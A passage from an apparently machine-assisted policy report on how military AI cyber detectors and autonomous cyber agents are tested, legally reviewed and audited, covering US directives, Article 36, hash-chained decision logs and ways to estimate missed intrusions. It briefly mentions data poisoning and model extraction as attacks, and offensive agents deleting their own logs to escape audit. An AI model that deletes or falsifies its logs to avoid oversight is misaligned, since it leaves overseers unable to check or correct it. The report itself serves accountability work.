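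However, this manual is about whether a system survives an attack. Testers of a detector would try to break into, disable or corrupt it. For AI, they should also consider whether an adversary could poison the training data or parameters, alter the analysis or extract the model. A detector could pass these tests and still miss every intruder on the network it protects. The manual also doesn't specifically require testers to measure the detector's false-alarm rate or precision.

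The manual comes closest to covering tests of detection when the detector is part of another system's defences. Testers of a ship's network, for example, also evaluate the defensive tools its crew will use. They attack the network and measure whether the crew and software can detect the attack, contain it and restore the ship's functions in time for the mission. This is a form of validation, and probably a better one than scoring the detector on recorded traffic. But a two-week test can't show whether the crew will still read the alerts after six months of false alarms.

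Some of its procedural rules are stricter than those for offensive tools. The test team must be independent of the developers and may not leave out a component because it knows the component will fail. Testers must reassess the risks when there are routine software releases, new attack techniques or changes of mission, so retraining a detector should also trigger a reassessment. The official who grants an authority to operate must receive all current test results every time. A quick scan like Project Gatekeeper's can supply some of the paperwork, but the manual doesn't let the authorisation process replace testing.

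In September 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a software policy that applies to national security systems and to work outside acquisition programmes, regardless of cost, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. The policy connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that developers use to deliver software. Depending on which tests developers put in the pipeline, each retrained version of a detector might have to pass a test using planted attacks before it reaches the network, or its code might only have to pass security checks.

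On a plain reading, the rules apply as follows:

| System | Offensive tools (3600.03) | AI manual (5000.101) | Cyber testing (5000.103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised detector bought through acquisition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised detector that a unit built itself | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Defensive agent built on a language model | No, unless it attacks or exploits other networks | No | Yes |
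| Offensive tool with a supervised classifier, under Title 10 | Yes | Yes, if acquired | Yes |
| Offensive agent built on a language model, under Title 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

These rules cover the defensive agent least well. It can disconnect a supply office from the network, but the only rule that clearly applies to it is about whether someone can hack it.

### The exemption for cyberspace

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt, and the technology must be auditable and explainable to the people responsible for it. Most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before formal development and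 again before fielding.

These requirements do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", although the directive covers other non-lethal and non-kinetic force. It would therefore apply to a drone that chose its own target and jammed the target's radio, but not to a software agent that chose its own target and wiped the target's disk.

The directive gives no reason for the exemption, which dates from its first version in 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that the reason was bureaucratic. The drafters thought autonomous cyber weapons mattered, but feared that including them would involve so many more offices and issues that the Pentagon would end up with no policy at all.

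There are also arguments for keeping the exemption from senior review. Software that acts without a person is routine in cyberspace, and it would be unreasonable to require three senior signatures for every tool that blocks an address. A flaw that an offensive tool relies on may disappear during a review that takes months. Offensive operations also have their own approval process, which can go as high as the president.

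The last of these arguments is the weakest. Someone who approves an operation decides whether the United States should attack a particular network at a particular time. That person doesn't necessarily examine how often the software misidentifies a machine, which a review of the weapon should establish. The point about routine tools is a good reason to exempt defensive software on one's own network, but not an agent that selects targets in somebody else's. The Pentagon also can't argue that cyber tools are harmless, because its own instruction for offensive tools includes manipulation that leads to physical effects, and Stuxnet had caused such effects before the directive existed.

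If the exemption were deleted, designers of cyber agents would have to provide for human judgement, realistic testing and auditable technology. Some agents could still avoid senior review, because the directive separately excuses autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and an agent that disables a server could easily qualify. To bring dangerous agents before senior officials, the Pentagon would have to narrow both the exemption and this exclusion, for example by requiring review whenever an attack could foreseeably cause physical harm or interrupt medical care.

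The definitions also cause problems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. This problem is worse in cyberspace. One agent might receive a list of 40 servers and choose the order in which to attack them, while another might receive only a description of the servers and find them itself. Most people would call the second agent autonomous, but the first may also have to decide whether a listed address still belongs to the same machine.

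### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't mention the directive's exemption for cyberspace, so the Pentagon could keep, narrow or remove it.

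No revised directive seems to have become public, so the 2023 text, with its exemption, is the latest one that outsiders can rely on. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. It didn't announce its revised targeting doctrine either, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which might deal with cyberspace. NDTV reported that the targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any. A revised directive could provide them.

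The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, or by October 3. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit these methods to two White House officials for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", and parts may be classified, so the agencies could have met the deadline without outsiders knowing. No version seems to have been published yet.

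Giving this task to the NSA makes sense because it has the expertise. But its director also heads Cyber Command, so the same officer now has a role in writing the test methods, decides on requests to waive tests, and commands many of the people who want to use the tools. Even if he does all three jobs conscientiously, it would be better if the independent testing office had to approve the methods.

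The memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers directly, because they would at least learn that a vendor had updated a model, though the memorandum doesn't require them to test it again.

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had required agencies to test high-impact uses of AI under realistic conditions. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy could matter more for detectors than a new Directive 3000.09 because it would cover the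 networks they run on.

Congress may also set rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate committee had approved such rules (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). They will not be binding until both chambers pass them and the president signs them.

### Legal review of new weapons

A state sets its own testing rules and can waive them. Most states also have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users can't direct it at a military objective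 or limit its effects as the law requires.

The legal review of a weapon differs from the legal assessment of a particular target. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can use it unlawfully. Similarly, a reviewer might approve a tool that wipes disks, but a commander's lawyer might still refuse to allow its use on a hospital's server.

The difference between reviewing a weapon and reviewing its use is less clear when software picks the target. A reviewer of a rifle can leave it to the soldier to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but when an agent chooses target machines by itself, its ability to distinguish them is part of the weapon. The reviewer therefore needs the agent's error rates on the types of network where commanders plan to use it. If the testers haven't measured how often it mistakes a clinic's server for a command server, the reviewer can't really say whether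 its users can direct it at military objectives.

About 175 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. Relatively few are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews, and hardly any publish the results. The United States isn't a party, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon and refers to the services' regulations for which ones need a legal review. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's General Counsel also helps review the legality of autonomous weapons submitted to the senior officials, but the exemption keeps cyber tools out of that process.

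The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) has the most detailed treatment of cyber means. A group of legal experts wrote it in a personal capacity at the invitation of the NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, and it isn't binding. The experts concluded that every state must ensure that its cyber means of warfare comply with the law of armed conflict, and that parties to the protocol also have the duty in Article 36. They disagreed about whether other states must hold a formal review. Most thought that advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could be enough.

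The manual counts cyber weapons and their associated systems as means of warfare. It defines a weapon by its use, or intended use, to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. An agent that destroys an industrial controller is clearly a weapon under this definition, while a detector that only raises alarms is not. A model that only recommends targets is harder to classify, because it harms nobody by itself. If officers approve nearly everything it suggests, the model and the approval procedure together are arguably a method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. I find this the better reading, though a state that wants to avoid a review can reasonably argue that the model doesn't need one because a person makes the decision.

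### When a retrained model needs another review

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when someone modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function, or modifies it after it has passed an earlier review. Engineers can usually agree on whether a hardware modification matters. But a developer who retrains a classifier every month keeps changing it without changing what it is for. A full legal review after each retraining would be mostly wasted work, though never repeating the review would be worse.

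Directive 3000.09 offers a useful test, even though it doesn't apply to cyber tools. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from those approved that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Under this test, adding power stations to the targets of a classifier trained to find military radars would clearly require a new review. Moving the classifier to a country where military and civilian services share far more equipment would also require one, even if the code hadn't changed. Routine retraining on last month's data would not require one, as long as the model behaved the same way.

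Behaviour has to be the test here, because the size of a change to the parameters says little about its effects. A practical solution is for the reviewer to list the facts on which the approval depends. For example, the reviewer might approve a model on condition that

- it mistakes a medical system for a military one in at most one case in 1,000,
- it works only on the types of network in the test, and
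- an officer approves each target and has at least ten minutes to do so.

After each retraining, the testers check the error rate again. If it still meets the condition, the approval stands. If it doesn't, the lawyers review the model again. By the rule of three, the model must handle about 3,000 independent cases involving medical systems without an error to show that it meets the condition. That is feasible with a large enough collection of test cases, but not if testers have to stage each one by hand. The condition about officers also needs checking, because a busier operation can violate it even if the software hasn't changed.

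A model that keeps learning during an operation doesn't fit this scheme, because the version used in an attack may be untested. The simplest remedy is to stop the learning before deployment and treat each later version as a separate modification. The model might perform somewhat worse when the adversary adapts, but the commander would at least be using the version that the lawyers approved.

Replacing a commercial language model is a harder case, because the mission and targets stay the same and an official could claim that nothing relevant has changed. But even two models from one vendor, Sol and Astra, behaved very differently in tests. Testers should treat a system with a new model as a new weapon until they have evidence that it isn't.

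### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain, by contrast, has a single directive for AI across the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence. The ministry published this directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, from planning to retirement, and requires each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Projects must assess ethical as well as technical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

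JSP 936 is a single directive for everything, which avoids the American problem of systems that none of several rules clearly covers. But it is general, giving principles and assigning responsibility, while Manual 5000.101 specifies which data testers should withhold from the developer. Neither document sets a maximum false-alarm rate for a detector.

Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the required reviews. The National Cyber Force, which combines military personnel with staff from the intelligence services, conducts Britain's offensive cyber operations. Part of that work runs under intelligence law, which has its own warrants and oversight, and public documents don't make clear how far JSP 936 applies to it. The boundary between military and intelligence law resembles the American one between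 Title 10 and Title 50, and it causes the same uncertainty about software that helps to choose targets.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, and later set up a board to turn them into a certification standard. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a shared system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation among the allies. That system should be useful for detectors on NATO's own networks, where the alliance controls the traffic and can test with it, but NATO can't force a member to test a national system in a particular way.

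NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations. An ally can volunteer to produce an effect, such as disabling a radar network, while keeping control of the tool and its secrets. The alliance's commander asks for the effect, and the ally decides how to achieve it. This protects the tool, but the other members have to trust the ally's tests and legal review without seeing them. Article 36 doesn't require the United States to conduct such a review. Allies could exchange a short statement of the tool's error rates and the conditions under which it fails, without describing how it works. It isn't publicly known whether any of them do this.

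A UN group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is due to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The current draft describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. A cyber agent might fit that description, but the draft doesn't mention cyberspace, and the talks have been about physical weapons such as drones and missiles. Most delegations probably wouldn't consider an agent that deletes files "lethal", even if the files belonged to an intensive care unit.

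A separate series of UN talks, which governments agreed in July 2025 to make permanent, deals with how states behave in cyberspace. These talks have produced voluntary norms, for example against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but no requirements for testing or reviewing the software that states use. Neither these talks nor those on autonomy deal much with autonomous cyber operations, so a government that wanted an international rule for autonomous cyber weapons would first have to persuade one of the two forums to take up the subject.

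## Auditing systems in use

Tests and legal reviews mostly take place before a command uses a system. Once the system is in use, someone outside the command may need to find out why the software disconnected a particular server, or whether a detector still works as well as it did in its last test. Explaining the disconnection requires records from the time of the decision. Checking the detector also requires finding attacks it missed, which is much harder because a missed attack leaves no alert.

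### What a decision record has to contain

To reconstruct one decision, an auditor needs:

- the input, meaning the data that the model read and the version of the software that prepared it,
- the model's version and settings, including the alarm threshold,
- the data that trained that version,
- the output and its score,
- what the operator saw and did, with times, and
- the authorisation in force at that moment.

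Suppose the record shows that a detector missed an intruder it had scored at 0.48 because an overworked analyst had raised the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 two days earlier. The miss came from a staffing problem, so retraining the model wouldn't fix it. An auditor who had only the score would probably have blamed the model.

For target identification, the record has to include the target list as it stood when the agent acted, because the military command may have corrected the list since, and the evidence about who controlled the address. If an officer approved a target after eight seconds, from a screen that did not show that a clinic used the same server, the auditor should be able to see both facts. An agent's record also needs every command it issued and every reply it received.

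If the features, score and settings for one session take up 2 kilobytes, the example network's 10 million daily sessions produce 20 gigabytes of records a day, or about 7 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard drive. The raw traffic is far larger, so a force might keep all of it for a few days and then only the part that belongs to alerts and to a random sample. Instruction 3600.03 requires archives of tests of offensive tools, but those archives don't show what a tool did in an operation.

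### Hash-chained logs

An auditor also needs some assurance that nobody changed the records after something went wrong. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. The fingerprints of SHA-256, a common hash function, are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A hash-chained log uses such a function as follows:

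1. The software writes an entry.
2. It joins the entry to the previous entry's fingerprint and computes a new fingerprint from the two together.
3. It stores the new fingerprint and uses it for the next entry.
4. Every hour, say, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the command.

A toy version with two-digit fingerprints, starting from 10, shows the effect. Each step multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new score in hundredths and keeps the last two digits. In this example, an analyst ignored an alarm with a score of 0.93, and someone later changes the score to 0.39 to make it seem that the detector missed the attack.

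| Entry | Original score | Fingerprint | Altered score | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 63 | 0.39 | 09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 82 | 0.41 | 04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 62 | 0.88 | 16 |

The forger can recompute every later fingerprint so that the altered log looks consistent. But the outsider has a note that the last fingerprint was 62, and can use it to detect the forgery. Without the hourly message, the chain doesn't protect against people who can rewrite the whole log, who usually include the system's administrators.

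The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a badly written program records "operator approved" whenever an approval window times out, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't reveal an action that the software never logged, so an auditor should compare the log with a separate record. If the firewall lists 480 disconnections and the log lists 471, nine are missing from the log. Someone can still alter the entries made since the last hourly message.

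An offensive agent that rarely contacts its operators could easily send them a 32-byte fingerprint of its log. The fingerprint would be useless, though, if the agent then deleted the log, as the agents in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents presumably would.

### Running the model again

Even with a complete record, an auditor who runs the original input through the original model often can't reproduce the output. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs can differ from the first sentence.

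Even without deliberate randomness, rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On most machines (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on how many other requests they are handling. This rarely changes the label a classifier assigns, but it can change one word in a language model's output, and all the text after it may then differ.

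The system's surroundings also change. An agent that looked up an address in March may get a different answer in June. The National Academies note that a software update to a sensor can shift the data a model receives. The old model may also no longer exist. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 13 purchases at four departments and agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services. When a vendor runs the model, the vendor decides how long to keep an old version, unless the contract specifies this.

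Re-running an agent helps the auditor judge how typical a decision was. If the agent disconnects the same server in 180 of 200 runs, the fault is systematic. If it does so in only three, the original decision was a rare event, which is harder to fix by retraining. The auditor still has to rely on the log to establish what the agent did in the original run.

### Looking for missed attacks

Reviewing alerts never reveals a miss, and random checks of the other sessions rarely do. The example detector passes about 10 hostile sessions a day among 9,989,910, so the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one of them is

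1 − (1 − 10/9,989,910)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Checking that sample would take 833 hours at five minutes per session. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the auditor would have to check about 2.6 million sessions, which would take more than 200,000 hours.

A clean sample also provides almost no reassurance. By the rule of three, finding no hostile sessions in a sample of 10,000 is consistent with a hostile rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 missed sessions a day. Since the detector catches 90 a day, the auditor could not rule out a detection rate as low as 3%.

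Auditors can learn far more about a detector's detection rate from planted test intrusions than from the random sample, with a tiny fraction of the work. If the detector flags 27 of 30 planted intrusions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 74% to 97%. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of attacks that the testers planted. If 60% of real attacks resemble those, and the detector catches 90% of them but only 20% of the rest, its real detection rate is 62%. Owners can also use planted intrusions to notice drift.

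This bias is probably large in military tests. The Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E) once warned that the people in charge of exercises seldom allowed realistic cyber effects because these would interfere with other training. It thought this gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence". In its review of fiscal 2022, DOT&E said that shortages of money and people still limited assessments against red teams imitating foreign states. A year later, it reported that many joint commands were making their exercises more realistic, but that it needed more red teams to keep up. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 now requires a certification to Congress before the defence secretary can eliminate certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National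 Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

In a targeted search, auditors check where misses are likely, such as among sessions just below the threshold or on machines that contacted a server now known to belong to an intruder. This finds real attacks, including some that no red team would have thought of. But it finds only attacks that fit the search criteria, so the number found is a poor guide to the total number missed.

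Auditors can partly correct for this by sampling at known rates. Suppose they pick out the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged sessions, check a random 2,000 of them and find one attack. They could reasonably estimate that the 10,000 contain about five attacks. This estimate is very rough, but it covers the whole suspicious group and not just the sessions they checked. It doesn't cover the remaining unflagged sessions.

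Auditors can roughly estimate the total number of missed intrusions from two separate searches. If one team finds six missed intrusions in a month, another finds four, and two are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 4 / 2 = 12. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The calculation assumes that an intrusion found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both teams will tend to find the intrusions that are easiest to detect, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 12 is better read as a minimum.

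### Four things to audit

An audit can examine a decision, a model, a process or an institution, and a good result for one doesn't mean the others are sound. For example, a command can follow every rule for retraining a detector and still end up with one that misses most intruders.

| Subject | Typical question | Main evidence | Best-placed auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Why did the software choose this machine, and did the authorisation cover it? | The decision record | Inspector general |
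| Model | How often is it wrong on current traffic? | The model, fresh test data, planted intrusions | DOT&E or outside evaluators with security clearances |
| Process | Did people test, retrain and approve as the rules require? | Test plans, waivers, logs of changes | Inspector general or GAO |
| Institution | Does the command have the people and incentives to find its own mistakes? | Budgets, staffing, interviews | GAO or congressional committees |

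The Pentagon's inspector general has the broadest access, because federal law entitles the office to the people and materials it considers necessary. The defence secretary can stop an audit that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. GAO also has a legal right to records but cannot sue for records on foreign intelligence.

Congressional committees receive written notice within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations. They can call witnesses and withhold money. Their staffs are small and mostly non-technical, so they rely on others' audits to answer any question about a model. Outside evaluators such as METR may have the best technical skills, but they can examine only what a command or company shows them.

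### What recent audits found

The most important recent audit of military AI concerned Project Maven, which uses software to find and track objects and people in images from drones and satellites. Maven isn't a cyber tool, but it raises similar questions about targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the imagery part of Maven, and its inspector general evaluated the work jointly with the Pentagon's inspector general. According to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the February 2026 evaluation found significant progress in bringing the software into use, but also found that the agency had no formal process for prioritising or standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The published summary gives no error rates.

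In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of Advana, a repository that gathers data from 437 systems for analysis across the department. The audit's objective was to assess controls meant to keep the incoming data reliable (DoW OIG, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's AI office had failed to put several of the required controls in place. This matters because a decision record built on such data could be wrong even if it were complete and unaltered.

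The closest thing to an audit of offensive cyber systems is DOT&E's assessment of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems that Cyber Command uses for its operations. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the architecture as a whole is effective, suits its users or would survive an attack. It recommended that Cyber Command speed up work on requirements for the whole architecture, repeating a recommendation from its reports for 2023 and 2024.

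DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Protection Team Readiness Reporting* made three recommendations about how defensive cyber teams report their readiness. GAO audited AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies and found that none of them was systematically collecting lessons from those purchases. All four agreed to start. GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose its Pentagon cases, but the list may not include the commands' "home brew" tools.

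Nearly all of this auditing covers processes and institutions. No public audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the error rate of a military cyber model or reconstructed one of its decisions, though a classified report may have done so.

According to the same report from NGA's inspector general, the accountants who examined the agency's 2025 accounts couldn't get enough evidence to judge them, so they issued a "disclaimer of opinion" stating this. Auditors of AI should do the same when a detector has no records, because "we couldn't check" is easily confused with "we found no errors" in a summary.

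### The testing office after the cuts

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. By January 2026, the number of posts had risen to 45.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and having less secure office space made classified programmes harder to oversee.

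The list of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. More telling, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new technology, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The article notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

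The staff cuts affected cyber testing less than most areas. By GAO's count, its assessment programme went from ten civilian posts to five and then up to nine, while the land warfare team went from 19 to four and then to five. But nine posts are very few for a department introducing agents as fast as the Army is, and new staff can't immediately replace the experience of those who left.

### Classified findings and suppliers' secrets

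Classification is the most obvious barrier to a public audit. The full Maven report is secret, and DoD OIG (2026) says that no redacted version is available. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists one open recommendation but omits its text. Yet the other inspector general on the evaluation published a recommendation that the agency write down a process for fielding Maven's AI, with milestones and a way of ranking requests.

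The best available remedy is for auditors with clearances to read everything and then publish a summary. But readers have to trust the summary, and the audited agency often helps decide what is secret. A rule fixed in advance would help, for example that every summary must state whether the auditors measured error rates, even if the rates stay classified.

Suppliers' secrecy needs a different remedy, because a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a company's trade secrets. The contract has to give the buyer rights to the data and the model's parameters, and the right to later testing. Even experienced buyers find this difficult. Maven's managers told GAO that they struggled to work out which rights they needed and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting on it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy an AI planning tool, which saved time, but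 it then couldn't require the vendor to do tests after the award.

The Pentagon has a strong incentive to take similar shortcuts. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using an authority that exempts it from most federal purchasing rules. GAO had found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, although they attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work.

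Auditors also need skilled staff to use their contract rights. Officials who buy network anomaly detection for the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told GAO that they rely on experts to oversee the vendor but had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which delayed their work. Even full access to a system may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, writing about lethal weapons, warn that auditors may be unable to establish with high confidence why a model made a particular decision.

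Adversaries can learn from audits too, mainly from detection rates for particular attacks. Publishing only totals, after a delay, removes most of this danger. But the command may have replaced the detector by then, and a total can hide a complete failure against one kind of attack.

An intruder would probably gain more from stealing the audit archive than from reading anything an auditor would publish. The archive holds the score of every session, so he could look up his own sessions and see how close each came to raising an alarm. A force should keep the archive on a separate network, with different administrators from those who run the detector. This makes the archive slower for auditors to use, but the added security seems worth the delay.

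### Independence and consequences

Auditors inside the Pentagon depend on people they may have to criticise. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. DOT&E has a duty to report to Congress, but the secretary still removed most of its civilian posts.

In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He also writes that it supports the secretary's plan for faster purchasing and will use more data from contractors' own tests. Using that data could save months, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. The evaluators should at least repeat a random sample of the contractors' tests themselves.

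The best way to keep an auditor independent is to protect its budget and term of office by law. GAO comes closest to this, since its head serves a 15-year term and answers to Congress, but even GAO needs the Pentagon's cooperation to find out what to ask for. GAO also asked whether DOT&E should have its own store of test data instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. Auditors who hold their own copies keep their access if someone else stops a contract, although any gaps in the original data remain in the copies.

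Audit findings often have no effect for years. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced in June 2026, will check open recommendations from five earlier reports, one of them from August 2023. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but Congress had not received the report by May 2026.

Some findings lead to action, but a recommendation can be closed as implemented before the underlying problem is fixed. In 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess whether the services' cyber training courses overlapped. The Pentagon completed the assessment in June 2026, and GAO closed the recommendation. The assessment confirmed the overlap and produced eight further recommendations, so the duplication may remain.

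For a detector or an agent, the strongest remedy is to make accreditation depend on fixing serious audit findings. If a command hadn't fixed such a finding within, say, 90 days, its permission to use the system would lapse unless a senior official renewed it in writing. Congress sometimes puts similar conditions on funding. The 2026 defence act limits spending on a project to connect the services' command systems until the secretary provides a framework for measuring its progress. Such a deadline works less well during a war, when the official will almost certainly renew the permission, but later auditors would still have a signed record of the decision.

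### Britain and the Netherlands

In two European countries, overseers of intelligence services can prevent or stop an operation, which American auditors cannot do. In Britain, a senior judge heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Warrants for hacking need approval from one of its judges after a minister has signed them, and its inspectors later check how the services used them. A panel of technical experts advises the office. The commissioner's annual report is public, apart from passages the prime minister withholds.

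This combination gives the inspectors' findings some force. In 2019, after MI5 disclosed serious problems with how it stored intercepted data, the judges wanted assurances about its safeguards before they approved more warrants. An American inspector general with the same finding could only have made a recommendation. The office's powers cover the National Cyber Force when it works under intelligence law, but not every military operation.

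In the Netherlands, one committee reviews requests to use intrusive powers, and another, the CTIVD, oversees the civilian and military intelligence services and can look directly into their systems. For investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, a temporary law in force since July 2024 moved some of the checks from before an operation to during it, because the services' hackers often can't say in advance which machines they will need to enter. In return, the CTIVD can order the services to stop and to delete what they collected, and the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

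The Dutch arrangement suits agents well because nobody can list in advance every machine an agent might enter. An overseer with live access to the log could check each new machine against the authorisation and stop the agent if it went outside the authorised scope. But the overseer would have as little time to act as any other supervisor of fast software. CTIVD's power also covers only intelligence work, so it cannot stop a cyber attack that the Dutch armed forces carry out under a military mandate.
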